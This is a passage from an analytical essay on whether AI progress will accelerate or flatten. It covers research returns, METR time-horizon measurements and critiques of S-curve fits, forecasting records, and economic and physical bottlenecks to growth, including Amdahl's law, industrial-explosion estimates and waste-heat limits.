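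Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The range is wide because nobody has good data on research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative research effort grew 128-fold over those seven years, r was about 1.35. If it grew 1,000-fold, r was about 0.95. A plausible error in measuring research effort could therefore change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

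### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They compared progress in several fields with the number of researchers, and found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. It declined similarly in research on crop yields and medicine.

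These findings support the limits argument less directly than they seem to. Chip research grew 18-fold over about four decades, so it doubled roughly every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times in each of those decades, so r for chips was about 5. Even though ideas were getting much harder to find, progress would have accelerated if the chips had done the research themselves, with research effort growing in proportion to their power. For the American economy as a whole, the same study implies an r of only about a third, far below the threshold. The answer for AI depends on whether AI research is more like chip research or like research across the whole economy.

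Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in a more general form that does not assume AI systems do all the research. It uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Software progress accelerates without more people or chips if

a + b × c > 1.

Here *a* measures how the pace of new improvements responds to the software already achieved, *b* measures how software efficiency raises AI capability, and *c* measures how AI capability raises the pace of improvements. Bloom and colleagues show that *a* is below 1 in ordinary industries, so a fixed number of human researchers produces slower and slower growth. AI adds a second term, making the total *a* + *bc*. With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.7 for *c*, the total is 0.92 and any acceleration fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and *c* rises to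 0.9, the total is 1.04 and progress keeps accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch index made it at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%. On these estimates, AI research was not yet accelerating by itself, though the 9% figure has been rising. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

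Even a favourable r may not be enough if experiments need more computing power, which adding AI researchers does not supply. Past estimates of r may also be too high, because the chips available for experiments multiplied while researchers were finding their improvements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a lack of chips. In another, which accounted for the growing scale of experiments at the frontier, they were strong complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however many AI researchers there were.

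The supply of chips could grow if AI made the economy richer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite.

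No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so some limit outside the simulation would have to take effect before the six years are up. The simulation shows that modest automation beyond software could overcome diminishing returns for a time. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Vinding, who predicts hardware and energy shortages, in effect denies that it will.

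## Has AI progress begun to flatten?

Most AI tests record the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly, so scores must eventually flatten because they can't exceed 100%. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That score can now grow by a factor of at most 1.06. Researchers call such a test saturated, and its future scores will look flat whether AI systems stop improving at mathematics or become ten times better at it.

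### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has no such maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

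p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is therefore one hour.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The professionals start without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer.

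The same formula shows how a capped score can trace an S-curve while ability grows exponentially. Suppose that a test contains only eight-hour tasks, β is 1, and the time horizon doubles every four months:

| Month | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 6% |
| 8 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 32 | 128 hours | 94% |
| 40 | 512 hours | 98% |

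The score rises more and more slowly after month 16, although the growth of the time horizon never slows.

METR can only measure time horizons reliably if it has tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a system can do nearly all the tasks, the uncertainty in its measured horizon becomes very large, but the horizon does not flatten as a test score would.

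From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster in recent years. On the enlarged collection of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the older collection, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the exact rate depends on the choice of tasks.

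ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. This would move the whole trend up or down without flattening it.

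### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had decided against a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

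Ge and colleagues also built a second model to explain why growth had looked exponential. It separates the ability of the basic language model from the gain that comes from training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

time horizon = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are both S-curves over time, and the constants γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

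A theorem in the paper extends the idea to any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If there are three curves and each at first doubles every year, their product grows eightfold a year. It grows about fourfold a year once the first curve has flattened, and about twofold once the second has. After the third curve's inflection point, the product can at most quadruple before it stops growing. An observer might mistake this for exponential growth until the last curve bends. On this account, AI progress continues only as long as new breakthroughs replace those that are running out. Ge and colleagues say that no one can tell from the data whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

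In the theorem, however, the percentage growth rate can only fall, and METR's data show it rising. The fitted model can reproduce the rise because its reasoning term switches on in 2024. It therefore describes a new technology's arrival after the fact and can't be used to predict the next one.

Ge and colleagues said their aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

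### Testing the curve

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the first model's implied ceiling can be compared with later measurements. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve should therefore have been at about 1.7 hours at its inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

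| Model | METR published | Time horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 | 0.8–3.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 or more | very wide |

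The estimate for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above the implied ceiling of 3.4 hours, but its confidence interval included the ceiling. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. The lower end of the Opus 4.6 confidence interval is 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling.

This comparison slightly favours the critics of the S-curve, because METR measured the last two models on the enlarged set of tasks, which gives recent models longer horizons. The larger set raised the estimate for o3 by 29% and for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it between 4.4 and 5.3 hours, still no higher than the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

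The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because few of the tasks were still difficult for it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The S-curve failed partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% gives a squared error of about 1,200, while putting the original GPT-4 at twice its measured 5.4 minutes gives only 29. The last few models therefore determine almost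 the whole shape of the curve.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, time horizons rose by a roughly constant number of minutes each month. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit put that point in the middle of this period. This is the error that Sandberg and colleagues described as usual in early fits.

The S-curve matched the 15 models more closely than METR's exponential did. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes, while the exponential missed by about 18. But the confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the difference between the two curves is much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR chose its curve to minimise a different kind of error.

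The second model is harder to test. It roughly follows METR's seven-month trend until mid-2026, which would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9 hours to about 6 hours by June 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point. The model multiplies two such curves, so its ceiling must be below about 24 hours, and it is probably nearer 12 because the base curve passed its inflection point long before June 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is above 12 hours, but METR considers its measurements in that range unreliable. A better test is whether growth slowed after June 2026.

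### METR's update of November 2026

METR's next large update showed no such slowdown on tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

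The results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the more open-ended tasks in the update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

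Models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to establish a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The training method helps to explain the gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check an answer immediately, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are hard to check.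 Progress on open-ended work could therefore follow a different S-curve from progress on programming, and begin to flatten earlier.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two weeks before the update, METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR access to its staff and to internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. METR found that progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In its overall judgment, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

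*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also guessed AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. A plateau would have produced a figure below 1.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

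The redactions matter especially for the limits argument. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion without its reasoning.

The acceleration is also less clear in Anthropic's released models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at these could see a single jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of improvement before and after. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Even so, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and a company might improve faster for other reasons, such as having more chips.

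### Naam's case for much shorter horizons

Naam, who doubted that intelligence can easily design greater intelligence, has also challenged the use of METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. Naam focuses on time horizons at 80% success. METR has not measured these for the newest models, so he uses other people's estimates, extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

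For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, are more than 110 times as long. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

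If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, or five doublings at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own figures show how much depends on the choice of 80%. The company estimated how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help. The first two rows of the table give those estimates, as The Rundown AI reports them. The last two are a rough calculation that fits METR's formula to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

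| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest rate but faster than its long-run trend. The horizon at 80% success hardly moved, so OpenAI's agents became able to complete many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, but the October figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

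The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

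Naam lists three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. The figure of 26.7 hours depends on that index. In October, Todd thought his forecast of about 6 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 was on track. If 6 hours is more accurate, the gap with OpenAI is about 30-fold instead of 133-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's own measure, which The Rundown AI describes, the share of its research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The rise is steep, but Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the measure can't be converted into a time horizon. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI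 and calls on Anthropic to release more.

The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask an agent to get an idea to work when it can't, while METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its collection. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. Impossible tasks affect horizons at 50% success much less.

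The size of the gap would not surprise METR, which expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the difference between its tests and real work. His evidence is therefore strongest against people who read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary job.

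OpenAI's announcements also need careful reading for this reason. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, because an agent may sometimes finish a task of several days and still fail most shorter ones. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

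### How forecasts have fared

If AI progress had begun to flatten in 2025, forecasts based on earlier trends should have been too high. Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most were too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
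| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

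Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged gains at low test scores. On a trend that doubles steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

Cotra made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

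AI progress has been slower than some forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment, and so far it hasn't.

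This record is evidence against a slowdown between early 2025 and late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about later years, because people who underestimated one stretch of a trend may overestimate the next. Also, most of the forecasts about AI ability that Todd scored concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### Bends that the data cannot exclude

Measurements from 2026 show that AI performance on well-specified software tasks has risen above its 2025 level, but it could still flatten later, because early data cannot reveal a distant ceiling. Alexander's rule for trends that nobody understands gave this one a 22% chance of ending within two years. Forecasters have reason to raise that estimate if they expect money or electricity to become scarce, and to lower it if they expect AI to keep speeding up AI research.

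AI progress on open-ended work may already have slowed, or may never have been as fast as progress on programming. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months and a changing set of tasks, and METR's ratings of test designs have only a few levels. To detect a slowdown, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks for several years and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This judging would be slow and expensive, which is one reason most tests use answers that a computer can check.

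Time horizons may also become less meaningful as they grow. Cotra observes that a person usually has to do a one-hour task alone, since each step depends on the last, whereas a team can divide a project of several months into parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might make steady progress on projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that would take one person a year might take a team only a few weeks, so the same AI system would have a much shorter horizon on that scale.

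## Do limits in other technologies cap what AI can achieve?

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, whereas Vinding argues that mature machines will limit how much those abilities change the world.

### Vinding's evidence from economic growth

Vinding points out that if every combustion engine had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people replaced them, however intelligent those people were. Even a pencil depends on tools from many industries. Vinding therefore expects growth to be fastest when many tools improve together, and to slow as more of them approach their limits.

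The slowdown in economic growth fits this view. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but about 3% a year in the 2010s. It has doubled about three times since 1960, and Vinding argues that in the past, three doublings had always brought faster growth. Growth in energy use has slowed too. Vinding infers that an economic explosion would require an explosion in energy production, and doubts that better software could cause one by itself.

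Vinding adds that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950. If mental ability were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen as computers took over more mental work, but it fell. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), makes a similar point. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, and American growth has stayed at about 2% a year.

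A reader of Vinding's essay attributed much of the global slowdown to population growth, which fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to about 1.2% in the 2010s. That drop accounts for 0.8 of the roughly two percentage points by which global growth slowed. The reader agreed that growth per person has also fallen in rich countries.

### A simple model of a bottleneck

Suppose that a project takes ten days, five for design and five for construction. If AI makes design instantaneous, the project still takes five days, so it is only twice as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

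1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Vinding asks why surpassing people at planning or coding should speed up growth when surpassing them at arithmetic did not. One possible answer is that arithmetic was only a small part of the economy's work, as in the first row of the table. Speeding up half of the work at most doubles the total speed, but increasing the share sped up from 90% to 99% raises the maximum tenfold. Computers' modest effect so far is therefore compatible with a very large effect once machines can do nearly everything.

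The result also depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, production requires inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If the first group accounts for a share s of total costs, the economy's output rises by a factor of

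(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>.

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula matches the last column of the table above. Other values give very different answers:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work (a third of costs) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
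| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, infinitely productive software would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ, so they calculate that perfectly automating all mental work would raise output by only about a fifth.

That calculation leaves out the workers whom automation frees. As Damon Binder points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), they could move to the tasks that still need people. If people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. But programmers can't quickly become electricians or nurses, so the smaller estimates are a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

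### What economists conclude about AI and growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make some goods cheaply, people spend a larger share of their income on the things that machines haven't improved (Baumol's cost disease). In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth stays steady, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income even when almost all tasks are automated.

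Growth can explode if machines take over every task, including research. In a simple version, the level of technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = A<sup>1 + φ</sup>,

where φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier. If φ is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and A becomes infinite after 1/(φg) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, this takes 100 years. If φ is zero or less, no explosion occurs.

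Aghion and colleagues describe three obstacles that could prevent an explosion. AI may never learn to do some essential tasks. New ideas may become harder to find, and getting better at searching doesn't increase the number that exist. Finally, the laws of physics may limit an essential process. They illustrate this third obstacle with power stations, which can't improve much because of the Carnot limit, whereas computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War.

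They do not forecast which outcome will happen. They say that even if the laws of physics ruled out infinite output, growth could still accelerate if machines took over the remaining tasks cheaply and kept improving somewhat.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This suggests that growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks, not from improving them at old ones. Other plausible values of σ give figures from 57% to more than 100%, and the calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task.

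In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate seen across American business. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, because automation may come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

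In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two groups disagree largely because of how seriously they take bottlenecks. But the bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is human labour, which improves slowly, while Vinding stresses machines near their physical limits. The difference matters because factories can increase the supply of machines but not of people.

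### More machines instead of better ones

A limit on a technology's efficiency does not limit how much of it can be built. Manufacturers can build a million more electric motors even if none is more efficient than existing ones, and the same applies to power lines, pumps and turbines.

Suppose an automated economy needs machines and buildings worth two and a half years of its output, and 5% of them wear out each year. If it invests 20% of its output, this stock grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If it invests 50%, the stock grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years, even though no machine has become more efficient.

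Today's economy can't grow this way for long, because new factories would soon run out of workers. Vinding accepts that people can build more machines but sees no reason why better software should greatly speed up their construction. Binder expects it to, because AI able to do all remote work could also control robots. Those robots could staff the new factories, including those that make robots.

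Researchers at Forethought estimated how quickly such a system could double. American factories produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could in principle replace themselves in about two years. Forethought guesses that AI management could cut this time to between six months and a year. A second estimate compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the wages of a productive manual worker and, after several adjustments, also gives about a year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

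The first estimate assumes that the mines and power stations that supply factories need no more capital per dollar of output than the factories do. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) avoids this assumption by using American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder added data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculated the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand if it reinvests everything.

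The table shows how the result changes as he adds constraints. It assumes that factories run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance:

| Constraints included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
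| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000. If it worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in about six weeks. Making robots and computers ten times more expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before accounting for the other constraints. The calculation includes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers.

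### Which industry would hold the others back?

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* redesigns production for an economy with almost free labour, for example by removing equipment that exists only for human workers. Binder used this redesign to calculate each sector's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what it supplies indirectly through other industries. Sectors with shorter payback times restrict growth less.

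| Sector | Payback time today | Payback time with solar power only |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The whole economy could double in about 7 months with today's mix of energy and in about 17 months with solar power alone. It grows more slowly than any single payback time would imply because it has to replace the capital of every sector.

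Electricity is therefore the most likely physical bottleneck, as Vinding suspected. Building more generating capacity could ease it, as could better efficiency. Binder designed a solar power system with very thin panels that would last only one year, since a fast-growing economy would soon replace them anyway. In about ten days, the system could generate the energy needed to make it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After accounting for factories and construction delays, Binder put the minimum doubling time at about 16 days.

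This design shows that being close to an efficiency limit may do little to restrict growth. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and they have barely improved in decades. Even if making materials took as much energy as it does today, the solar-powered system could double in weeks.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says this solar study is the only public example it knows of that combines detailed engineering with assumptions about advanced AI. Forethought based its upper limit for the speed of industrial growth partly on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence about machines.

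All these estimates assume that AI and robots can do every necessary job. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing all human work. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology.

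He also expects a slow start, because the factories and robots don't exist yet. Even after suitable AI arrived, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

### How long could growth run before heat stopped it?

Murphy's argument about energy sets a limit on quantity. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose more heat only by becoming warmer. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), estimates the average surface temperature in kelvin as

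T = [(S + H) / (4 × 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>)]<sup>1/4</sup> + 33.

S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun. H is the heat from human energy use, measured the same way. The 33 degrees approximate the greenhouse effect. People now use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), so H is only 0.14 watts per square metre.

Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. The table compares this with the much faster growth of an automated economy whose energy use rises in step with its output:

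| Point reached | Energy use, relative to today | At 2.3% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C of warming from waste heat | 110 times | 200 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,600 times | 400 years | 26 years | 13 years |
| The surface reaches the boiling point of water | 15,000 times | 420 years | 28 years | 14 years |

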